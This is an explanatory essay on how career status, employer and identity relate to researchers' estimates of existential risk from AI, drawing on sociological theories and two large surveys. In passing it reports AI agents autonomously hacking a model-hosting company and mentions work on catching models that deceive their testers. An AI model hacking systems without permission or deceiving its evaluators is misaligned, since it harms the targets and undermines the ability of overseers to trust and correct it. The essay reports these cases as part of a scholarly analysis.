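# How professional status and identity shape positions in debates about AI risk

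## The disagreement over AI risk and the groups that take part in it

People who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much harm it could do. Some expect it to kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Others regard that as fiction and worry about more ordinary harms, or about very little. Well-qualified people hold each of these views, so an outsider who wants to defer to the experts must first choose among them. Participants in the dispute often attribute one another's opinions to jobs, friends, disciplines and money.

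### What the dispute is about

The most serious claims concern existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) gave the standard definition of such a risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early or drastically and permanently ruin its prospects. Extinction is one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape but later loses everything.

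P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear reasoning, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. The numbers are hard to compare because people define doom differently, have different time limits in mind, and do not always say whether they are assuming that someone builds superhuman AI. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts only extinction. Someone can also give a low number and still take the risk seriously. Gowers estimates that cutting the probability by 0.1% would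 save more than eight million lives in expectation. Some critics think that quoting a P(doom) mainly signals membership of a group that takes the subject seriously, which would make the numbers difficult to use in studying groups.

Even so, differences of definition cannot explain the whole range of views. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century at 99.9%, as IBTimes UK reported in *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and now head of a new company, AMI Labs, is not worried about extinction "at all", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also used the two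 men to mark the ends of the range. Many opinions fall in between. In September 2026, for example, a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Yampolskiy and LeCun both see that AI systems fail, but they disagree about whether engineers can keep fixing the faults as the systems grow more powerful. Yampolskiy argues that no AI system used so far has been completely reliable, and that a failure in a later one could be catastrophic. LeCun blames failures on poor design and poor oversight, and calls the recent ones "totally preventable".

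As of late 2026, AI systems can do original mathematics at the highest level. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes AI resolving one of the field's biggest open problems. AI systems can also carry out long technical operations without step-by-step direction. Forlini recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own. Opinions about AI voiced in 2019 or 2023 were about much weaker systems.

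### Who works on what

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems more capable. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta do much of it, as do university machine learning departments.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. The term also refers to the community that does this work. Yampolskiy coined it in a 2011 publication, according to the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024). AI ethics focuses on the social harms of AI in use, such as bias, surveillance and unfair labour conditions.

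AI ethics and AI safety have different institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) easily collected papers on AI ethics for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, because the field has two main conferences, both of which date from 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest work often appears in preprints and on blogs, so they had to gather many of the safety papers from a list of 35 organisations and from individual authors. The list includes small non-profits, university centres and the British government's AI Security Institute, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. The same employer can therefore house both capabilities research and safety research. In an interview with Coffman, in *Heading off catastrophe*, Yampolskiy asks for pressure on people "irresponsibly moving too quickly on AI capabilities development", some of whom work for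 the same companies as his allies in AI safety.

Relations between the AI safety and AI ethics communities are often poor. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently thought the two terms were nearly synonymous, then learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places most of his own work on the safety side, thinks this is overstated but not baseless, and attributes the conflict mainly to competition for attention and resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see the conflict as involving boundary work, meaning efforts to distinguish real expertise from what falls outside it. Members of each community argue over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and over which publications should confer standing.

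### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known collective document in the debate is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such dangers as pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning; professors from American, European and Chinese universities; a US congressman; climate scientists; and Bill Gates. The Center sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and some of the placements are odd. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind are listed as scientists, but Sam Altman of OpenAI is not, and Joseph Sifakis, who won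 the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), is listed under notable figures. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later mapped the divide between safety and ethics with Gyevnár, is listed as a scientist.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk contains no argument. The Center supported it by citing the standing of the people who had signed. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists, people who wrote the standard textbooks on three branches of the subject, and the scientists behind famous AI systems. It also notes that leaders from Meta, then LeCun's employer, had not signed.

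The list of signatures is limited evidence of what experts think. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and a person who puts it at 90% could both sign, and so could people who want opposite policies. The list also does not show how many equally eminent people read the sentence and declined to sign. It did establish that people at the top of the profession shared the worry, so critics could no longer dismiss it as a preoccupation of outsiders.

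### Status and identity

Professional status is a person's standing in a line of work. Its usual signs are credentials, citations, prizes and appointments, and the Center used nearly all of them in its press release. Professional identity is the kind of professional a person is, by discipline, employer and community. A professor of computer science and a professor of philosophy may have equal status but different identities. A new recruit to a company's safety team shares an identity with the team's director but has lower status.

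High status does not determine a famous researcher's position on AI risk. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and disagrees with both. Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. But these few cases cannot show whether status and position are correlated among the thousands of people who work in the field. If they are, there are at least five possible explanations.

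### Five ways a job and an opinion could come to match

Selection means that people who are already worried, or already unworried, choose jobs and communities where their view is common. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced a move into AI safety. People seldom change careers for a single reason, and Gowers gives two for this move. Tsimerman was very worried about extinction, and he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. If safety researchers were surveyed a year later, Tsimerman would presumably say he was worried, but he was worried before he took the job.

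People may also learn something from the work. Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute without being an expert or sharing the same degree of alarm, and then began to read. He came to see his earlier objections as first reactions that already had well-known replies. He had put off the reading partly because he feared it would give him moral duties he did not want. Similarly, Field found in a survey that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with concepts from the safety literature. This could mean that knowledge produces concern, or equally that people who think the danger is imaginary do not bother to study it.

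Access to evidence is different from skill or learning. Employees of an AI company may see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders could not learn about by reading, but this access may make them good witnesses on only some points. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI might soon kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejected the forecast but defended part of Coxon's testimony. Marcus thought that about three years inside the two companies had put Coxon in a position to report what people there think, but that other claims Coxon made were outside his expertise.

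People in the debate most readily explain positions by material interest, but that explanation is too flexible. Jordan told Cerf that company heads who warn of catastrophe attract attention and prepare an excuse for missed targets once their firms are publicly traded, and that young employees who resign in protest already have their stock options. LeCun, who is just as sceptical, told Forlini that the same warnings are bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They cannot both be right about how alarm affects the industry's fortunes, at least for the same firms over the same period. An appeal to interest is convincing only if the person making it can specify beforehand which opinion would be profitable.

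Through socialisation, people take on the views of the group they work in. Jordan describes young company staff, many with humanities backgrounds and no experience of building products, who are surrounded by talk of superintelligence. Gowers remarks, without hostility, that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "in some circles" not an extreme position. It can be reasonable to take colleagues' views into account. In 2024 Hinton put the danger at more than 50% based on his own independent impression, but at 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him. A stated probability can therefore partly reflect what a person's peers believe.

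### One answer, five histories

Anna Lind, a hypothetical researcher, has a doctorate in machine learning, works on the safety team of a large AI company, and says in a survey that AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

Lind may have already thought so as a student and taken the job for that reason. She may have used to say 2%, then learned from three years of trying to make models behave reliably how hard it is. She may have read internal test results that the company has not released. Her team's budget may depend on the danger being real. Or everyone she has lunch with may give a figure between 10% and 40%, so that 20% seems a sensible answer. Her survey answer would be the same in each case, and several of these explanations could be true at once. If Lind instead worked on a product team and answered 0.1%, she might have chosen the job because she saw no danger in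 it, learned from daily faults how limited the systems are, seen reassuring results in private, held shares that regulation would hurt, or picked up her colleagues' boredom with the subject.

To separate the explanations, a researcher would need answers from more than one date. Lind's opinion in the week before she joined the company would show how much selection explains. If the company published its internal results and outside specialists moved towards 20% after reading them, that would support the evidence explanation. Lind's opinion a year after she left would bear on both interest and socialisation, but it would not distinguish between them, because people who leave a company tend to lose their salary and regular contact with colleagues at the same time.

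### Three questions

Connecting careers with opinions about AI risk involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

1. Do status or identity and position correlate? Do professors, say, give lower probabilities than students, or company staff lower ones than academics?
2. Does one cause the other? Lind's case shows how little a correlation reveals about this. The influence can also run from opinion to status, since a public warning may make an unknown employee famous or cost a senior one a post.
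3. Does the cause bear on whether the position is true?

Participants often jump from the second question to the third. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Häggström takes more care than most. He first asks whether existential risk from AI is real, argues that it is, and only then offers psychological explanations of why some AI ethicists dismiss it. This is the right order, but his explanations depend heavily on his judgment that the ethicists' arguments are weak or missing. A reader who thinks better of those arguments has no reason to look for psychological causes.

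The causes of a belief still matter, however. If Lind would have said 20% whatever the facts were, because of her budget or her lunch companions, then her answer is no evidence about AI. An outsider should set it aside without concluding that the true figure is lower. If she said 20% because of test results that would have looked different in a safer world, her answer deserves extra weight, even from people who cannot see the results. Selection by itself doesn't settle whether her answer is evidence, because that depends on what convinced her as a student.

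## Sociological theories of status and expertise, and what they predict

Sociologists and psychologists have studied how status and group membership affect opinions and claims to expertise in disputes over subjects such as phrenology, nuclear missiles, contaminated sheep and guns. Five of the resulting theories can be applied to AI. Some concern what people believe, while others concern who counts as an expert or how sure people are, and it is easy to confuse these kinds of theory.

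### Drawing the line around science

Philosophers have long tried, without reaching agreement, to identify the property that separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists draw this boundary in public and what they gain by it. He defined boundary work as scientists attributing selected characteristics, such as a method or a set of values, to science to build a social boundary between it and some other activity. Those inside the boundary get research money, teaching posts and a hearing in court.

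Gieryn's main case is John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London, who campaigned for public support of science in the late Victorian period. The churches and the engineers stood in his way. The churches had authority over nature as well as morals, and power over education. Many Britons believed that engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without any help from scientists. Tyndall described science as useful and tied to observable facts when he argued against religion. When he argued against the engineers, he described it as theoretical, concerned with unseen causes, and valuable as culture whether or not anyone could use it. One of his examples was brewers, who had learned from experience which conditions made good beer but not why, and so could not explain why a batch went sour.

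These two descriptions do not fit together well, but Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, since science is both practical and theoretical. Tensions like this let scientists truthfully describe their work in several ways, and their interests guide which description they give to each audience.

Boundary work is likely on three occasions. The first is when a profession tries to expand its authority into territory that others claim, as Tyndall did. The second is when members of a profession want to keep authority for themselves and expel rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who judged character from the bumps on a person's skull. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, told audiences to test the doctrine by observing nature for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to produce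 one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already expressed their contempt and could not judge fairly. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also refused to let him form a phrenological section, although physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas.

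The third occasion arises when scientists want to protect their autonomy and blame outsiders for unwelcome consequences. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and wanted tighter controls on publication. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that universities produce basic knowledge and had contributed very little to the leak. In the same report, the panel reminded legislators that American technological leadership rests on science. Gieryn points out that both claims can be true, since basic knowledge turns into products with time. But the panel stressed the distinction between basic and applied research when it wanted freedom from controls and played it down when it wanted funds.

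The theory predicts how people will argue, not their P(doom). On this theory, when philosophers or bloggers warn of catastrophe, established machine learning researchers would define expertise narrowly, by technical work or publications. People without those credentials would sound like Combe, saying that anyone can follow the argument and that the recognised experts are prejudiced. A professor who tells a philosopher that only people who build AI understand it would tell a company engineer that building something is not the same as understanding it. Researchers who face regulation would say the danger comes from other people misusing their work, while telling funders that the work will change the world. As AI safety gains its own jobs and grants, its members would begin to define expertise more narrowly. This last prediction is useful because it concerns a change over time, which an observer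 can date.

A group that kept the same definition of expertise against every opponent, including those against whom it did badly, would count against the theory.

### Standing as a kind of capital

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that a scientist's authority is technical ability and social power at once, so it cannot be divided into real ability and mere reputation. *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (Bourdieu, 1975) describes science as a field in which researchers compete for a monopoly of this authority. *El campo científico* (Bourdieu, 1976), a translation of a French article, points out that people who assess a student's or a researcher's ability already know how prestigious the person's institution is, and that this knowledge always influences their assessment.

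Recognition of this sort is scientific capital, which researchers accumulate and can exchange for posts, funds and influence. Schirone (2023), in *Field, capital, and habitus*, distinguishes it from academic capital, which comes from bureaucratic roles in institutions, such as those with the power to grant degrees. A dean who publishes little may have plenty of academic capital but little scientific capital. In AI, a company's head of research, who decides who gets computing time, has similar institutional power, which need not match the person's reputation among scientists.

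Researchers also compete over what counts as good science. In Bourdieu's account, the dominant researchers are those who impose a definition of the best science that matches the resources they already have and the work they already do. His example is the head of a large research bureaucracy who presents large sample surveys and statistical analysis as the universal scientific method, though these methods favour people with big budgets and many assistants. The parallel in AI would be a rule that only work on the largest models is serious research, which would favour the very few organisations that can pay for it.

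Established researchers therefore tend to conserve the existing standards. Newcomers have two main strategies, which Bourdieu called succession and subversion. In succession, they work on approved problems and wait for the usual rewards. In subversion, they reject the standards by which their seniors earned their standing and propose others. Subversion is riskier because newcomers need recognition from the people whose capital it would devalue. In a 1976 talk, Bourdieu said that every field contains some version of this struggle between newcomers who try to force their way in and dominant members who defend a monopoly. Fowler (2020), in *Pierre Bourdieu on social transformation*, argues that this theory, often read as an account of why nothing changes, is also a theory of change, in which heretics sometimes bring about "symbolic revolutions".

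Researchers with plenty of capital may also move to a less prestigious field, where competition is weaker and the same capital brings more recognition. Tsimerman's move to AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in mathematics fits this pattern, but so would the move of any eminent person who left only out of fear.

Bourdieu concluded that scientists who appeal to an authority outside their field earn only discredit. In the early 1960s, for example, some physicists announced discoveries in the *New York Times*, and their colleagues disapproved so strongly that the editor of a leading physics journal refused to publish work that the daily press had already reported. By that reasoning, researchers who warn the public about AI should lose standing among their colleagues, and the loss would hurt junior researchers most.

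In its simplest form, the theory predicts that the most honoured people in machine learning will give low estimates of AI risk, because a high estimate would imply that their life's work is dangerous and that other people's skills, in security, philosophy or policy, now matter more than theirs. Newcomers who follow the path of succession should give the same answers as their seniors. High estimates should come from newcomers who want to change what the field values, and from people entering from outside it. Each group should favour a measure of expertise on which it scores well. This simple form of the theory would be wrong if standing in machine learning had no connection with estimates, or if the most honoured researchers were the most worried.

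AI does not match Bourdieu's picture of a field very closely. Bourdieu described researchers whose only customers are their competitors, whereas AI researchers also work for companies, governments and a paying public. Schirone reports that the sociologist Michael Burawoy thinks Bourdieu overestimated how independent universities are of the market, and that Gil Eyal thinks the theory works better within fields than between them. Eyal's criticism makes the theory harder to apply to AI safety, which may itself be a space between fields.

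### Experience without certificates

Gieryn and Bourdieu explain how people gain recognition as experts. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, asked who deserves that recognition. They thought other sociologists had shown convincingly that certified scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge, but had given no reason not to consult everyone.

Collins and Evans base their answer on types of expertise, which they drew from their own fieldwork. A sociologist who starts studying a group of physicists has no expertise in their field. With long acquaintance, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and analyse what they do. Few sociologists reach contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the physics. Collins and Evans added referred expertise for people such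 as managers of large scientific projects, who cannot do most of the work they supervise but have done comparable work elsewhere and know what it involves.

The case Collins and Evans discuss most comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne. Radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Local sheep farmers knew how their animals grazed and how rainwater behaved on the hills, and they had farmed for decades near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans saw the farmers as a second small group of specialists, one without certificates, whereas many readers had concluded from the case that ordinary people have expertise too.

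The farmers also owned the sheep, which gave them a right to be heard that had nothing to do with expertise. To separate this stake from expertise, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought all the farms just before the explosion and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired the stake overnight, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. Participants in the AI debate often confuse the two. Everyone has a stake in not being killed by AI, and therefore a claim to a say in policy, but that stake does not qualify anyone to estimate how likely AI is to kill people.

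The theory can also rule people out as experts. In 1984 the British electricity board crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, and its chairman told television viewers that the result should convince them the flasks were safe. Other specialists noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug in and made the collision worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. Viewers had no way of knowing that this mattered. Collins and Evans put most scientists in the same position as the viewers, arguing that outside their own specialisms, scientists have no more authority than other citizens.

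On this view, a Turing Award does not by itself make anyone an expert on AI catastrophe. An engineer who trains large models has contributory expertise in training them. Someone who has spent years trying to catch models deceiving their testers has contributory expertise in that problem, and a historian of arms control may have it on whether rival states would agree to slow down. A philosopher who has talked with all three may have only interactional expertise, and an eminent specialist in image recognition may have only referred expertise. Collins and Evans also describe "reflexive historical sciences", such as the study of climate change, which deal with a single course of events that human choices will partly determine. They expected no consensus on such matters in the foreseeable future, and thought that students of politics and policy belonged among the technical experts. AI catastrophe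 seems to be an even clearer case, so the group of experts should cover many subjects but include few people.

This is a recommendation, so it yields a prediction only if we also assume that relevant experience changes people's judgement. If it does, estimates of AI risk should vary with experience of the particular problem and hardly at all with degrees or prizes, and machine learning researchers who have never worked on safety should answer much like other educated people. The theory does not predict whether experience makes people more or less worried. Finding that credentials still predict estimates among people with the same experience would count against the theory.

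Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised starting the analysis from the "core-set", the small group of scientists whose work bears directly on a disputed question. Those scientists are fairly easy to identify for gravitational waves, but participants in the AI risk debate disagree about which work bears on the question. Other commentators told Collins and Evans that the real experts in a dispute can be identified only after it is over. Collins and Evans replied that governments cannot wait that long.

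### Certainty and distance from the work

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie 1998) discusses a pattern from *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers closest to the design and testing of the guidance systems had doubts about the missiles' accuracy. Officials and officers who were committed to the missile programmes, and who used the accuracy figures but did not produce them, were much more confident. Doubt was also high among people who were alienated from the programmes or committed to a rival weapon, such as the bomber. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work is therefore high at both ends, and the dip in the middle is called the certainty trough.

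The engineers had good reasons for doubt. Nobody could test a missile on the route it would fly in a war, so they had to infer its accuracy from flights over other routes, and the inference was reliable only if the routes were similar enough. An article in The New York Review of Books, based on interviews with scientists and former officials, described one problem, the "bias factor". Bias is the distance between the centre of the area where a group of missiles lands and the centre of the target, so the missiles can land close together and all miss. AI testers have to make a similar inference from models in a laboratory to later, more capable models in the world. Yampolskiy and LeCun's disagreement about whether engineers can go on fixing faults is partly about how much the future will resemble the present.

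Collins and Evans describe something close to the certainty trough with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". Scientists at the centre of a dispute reach certainty slowly because they keep hearing their opponents' objections. Everyone else learns of the dispute from journals, colleagues and the press, which all have to simplify it. People who use the knowledge also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to impose a carbon tax, and have little use for small uncertainties.

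Collins and Evans expect the most certainty from scientists just outside the specialism, while MacKenzie expects it from people committed to the technology. A computer scientist who works on databases and has nothing invested in AI should therefore be very sure of their views on AI risk according to the first account, but not especially sure according to the second.

Applying the trough to AI requires choosing a claim that people can be more or less certain about. One candidate is that companies can keep advanced AI under control. The trough predicts that researchers who train and test the models will be less sure of this than the executives, investors and sales staff who rely on their reports, and that critics outside the industry will doubt it. Another candidate is that AI will probably destroy humanity. Here the trough predicts that people who work out the arguments and run the experiments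 will hold the claim less firmly than the campaigners and donors who rely on their work. If a trough appeared for only one of these claims, distance from the work could not fully explain how certain people are.

P(doom) is a poor measure of certainty. Someone who says 99.9% and someone who says 0.1% are both nearly certain about what will happen. Someone who says 10% is uncertain about the outcome, but may be either guessing or quite sure that 10% is the right number. A fair test would be to ask people for a range, or to record how far their estimates move when new evidence arrives. The theory would fail if the people doing the research were as certain as the people promoting it.

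### Dangers that threaten an identity

White men in the United States worry less than women and members of minorities about a wide range of risks. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in ways that support their cultural identities. In a study of 1,800 people, they found that the difference was due to white men with hierarchical and individualistic outlooks, meaning those who favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference. These men were sceptical when others condemned as harmful an activity that was part of their identity, such as owning guns.

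Identity-protective cognition can occur without dishonesty or a financial interest. A gun owner who reads a study finding that guns are dangerous looks hard for flaws in it, and accepts a reassuring study more readily. The owner's opinion has almost no effect on how dangerous guns are, but changing it could lose the owner the respect of friends.

Kahan and colleagues were writing about cultural identities, so applying their theory to professions requires a further assumption. Toxicologists and nuclear scientists judge risks differently depending on where they work, but employers and training could also explain this. If professional identity has the same effect as cultural identity, the theory predicts that people who think of themselves as builders of AI will dismiss warnings about it. Members of the AI safety community, who may take pride in having seen the danger early, will be just as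 reluctant to accept reassuring evidence. The theory also predicts that people who identify most strongly with either side will be the most certain, and that each side will think the real experts are the ones who agree with it.

Unlike self-interest, this explanation predicts that a university researcher who owns no shares in any company but strongly identifies as a builder will dismiss warnings as readily as a company engineer does, while an engineer who sees the job as a way to pay the rent will not. Comparing such people would help test the theory, but an experiment would be better because people also choose jobs that suit their identities. Researchers could give builders the same evidence of danger in two versions, one that blames the people who build AI and one that asks for their help in making it safe. If builders found both versions equally convincing, that would count against the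 theory.

### The predictions side by side

| Theory | Estimates of AI risk | Who is most certain | Who counts as an expert | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary work (Gieryn) | No direct prediction. Researchers facing regulation blame misuse of their work. | No prediction | Narrow definition from people with credentials, wide from people without. Both change with the opponent. | A group keeps one definition against every opponent, even at a cost to itself |
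| Scientific capital (Bourdieu) | Low among the most honoured machine learning researchers and juniors who follow them. High among newcomers who reject the field's standards. | No prediction | Each group favours measures on which it scores well | Standing in machine learning has no link with estimates, or the most honoured worry most |
| Types of expertise (Collins and Evans) | Vary with experience of the specific problem, in an unspecified direction | Scientists just outside the specialism | Many subjects, few people (a recommendation) | Credentials predict estimates among people with equal experience |
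| Certainty trough (MacKenzie) | No prediction, except that outside critics doubt AI is controllable | Executives, investors and campaigners who rely on other people's research | No prediction | Those who do the research are as certain as those who promote it |
| Identity-protective cognition (Kahan and colleagues) | Low among people who see themselves as builders, high among people who identify with AI safety | Strong identifiers on both sides | Each side credits experts who agree with it | Builders respond alike to evidence that blames them and evidence that does not |

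Some of these predictions conflict. MacKenzie's theory predicts that a safety researcher who runs experiments all day and whose friends all work in AI safety will be rather unsure about the danger, while Kahan's predicts that the same person will be very sure. Other predictions can fail separately. A survey in which famous professors were as worried as their students would count against Bourdieu's theory but not against MacKenzie's certainty trough.

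### Whether the theories explain too much

A sceptic will say that theories like these can explain any position once it is known. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award and hold about as much scientific capital as anyone in AI, yet they disagree about AI risk. A follower of Bourdieu can say that LeCun is defending the field that made him eminent, and that Hinton is using his capital in a new field where it gives him more influence. If they had held each other's opinions, the same explanations would have worked with the names swapped. Boundary work is nearly as flexible, because a narrow definition of expertise can be read as an attempt to monopolise authority and a wide one as an attempt to expand it. Identity-protective cognition explains nothing if the opinion to be explained is the only evidence of a person's identity.

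Bourdieu did little to make his concepts less flexible. In Bourdieu and Wacquant (1992), he defends "open concepts" and says that many of the gaps critics complained about were deliberate. Open concepts help a fieldworker find out what counts as capital in an unfamiliar field, but they also let a careless user decide what counts as capital after seeing who said what.

The theories apply to sociologists as well. Collins and Evans urged sociologists of knowledge to claim their place as experts on knowledge, and reserved a right to disagree with scientists about who is an expert. Gieryn would call this boundary work that expands a profession's authority. Gengnagel, Schmidt-Wellenburg and Lebaron (2025), in *Governing (by) Expertise*, accept that sociology must examine the conditions of its own production, because the forces it analyses also shape it. Bourdieu warned more harshly that a sociology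 of science that studies only its opponents' strategies is just the most respectable way of discrediting them. His criticism applies to a sociologist who traces the beliefs of AI safety researchers to their donors but never asks who funds critical studies of technology.

The theories would refute themselves only if finding a social cause for a claim made the claim worthless, and the sociologists who proposed them did not think it did. Gieryn warned against treating scientists' accounts of science as illusions concocted to serve their interests. In *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, Bourdieu argued that science makes progress because scientists have to convince their most competent and critical competitors. Ambitious scientists therefore have a reason to find sound arguments, and their rivals have a reason to find mistakes. This works only if the rivals can check the arguments. In the dispute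 over AI risk they often cannot, because companies keep some models and test results private and nobody can test predictions of extinction by experiment.

Sociological theories of status can be tested if their predictions are fixed in advance. Before looking at any answers, someone testing Bourdieu's theory on AI can specify that machine learning is the field, that citations measure capital, and that researchers with more citations should give lower estimates of AI risk. A survey could then show that this prediction is wrong. Bourdieu's texts do not dictate those choices, so a defender could respond that prizes would have been a better measure than citations. Changing the measure once and testing again would be reasonable, but if defenders changed it after every failure, the theory could not be tested. Hinton's and LeCun's views cannot serve as tests, because anyone who derives predictions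 today already knows what they think.

A successful prediction may be only weak evidence for a theory. If highly cited researchers gave low estimates of AI risk, that would fit Bourdieu's theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that they know more about AI and the danger is small. Predictions are most informative when the simpler explanation does not also make them. For example, knowing more about AI would not explain why someone changes their definition of an expert from one opponent to the next, or finds the same evidence less convincing when it comes with blame.

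## Large surveys of AI researchers: career stage, employer, country and gender

In its simplest form, Bourdieu's theory predicts that the most cited machine learning researchers will give the lowest estimates of AI risk. Two surveys of AI researchers are large enough to check predictions like this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 people gave in the summer of 2024.

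The two best-known results look contradictory. In the first survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. In the second, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Estimates of extreme risk in the first survey varied little by rank or employer. The second team reports that worry about existential risk did not differ between employers.

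### What the two teams asked

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, and her team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. About 15% replied.

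Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and between 41% and 51%, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave 5% or more to extremely bad ones.

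O'Donovan and his colleagues in the department of science and technology studies at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people with papers on a popular preprint site. They offered no payment and did not ask for probabilities. Respondents ticked items on lists of benefits and harms, agreed or disagreed with statements, and answered an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers to the open question by hand into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

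### Career stage

Grace and colleagues compared senior respondents with the rest by the share who gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Began a doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
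| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Bourdieu's prediction fails for citations, the obvious measure of scientific capital. Researchers with at least 10,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to give 5% or more. Time in the field seems to fit the theory better, since the share giving 5% or more falls steadily with experience, to 48% among the longest-serving. But that decline may have other causes than status. People who have spent twenty years in AI have seen earlier predictions about it fail, and they formed many of their views when the systems could do much less.

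Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect. That seems right, but the test is weak. They do not give group sizes. They looked up citation counts for a random sample of 369 respondents, and if the table uses only that sample, the group with 10,000 citations is tiny. Even in a group of fifty, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. They also found no significant link between citations or time in the field and when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, but each group in that comparison had only about fifty people.

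The most eminent researchers, those with over 1,000 citations, were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. If those who declined were less worried than those who answered, standing and opinion are more closely linked than the table shows.

### Employer

Respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median probability, 5%, to both extremely bad outcomes and extinction. Industry researchers were slightly more optimistic about good outcomes. Their median for extremely good outcomes was 12.75%, against 10% in universities, and they gave 30% rather than 25% to outcomes that were good on balance. This difference is hard to explain by a simple wish to protect their companies' products, because industry researchers did not think catastrophe was less likely.

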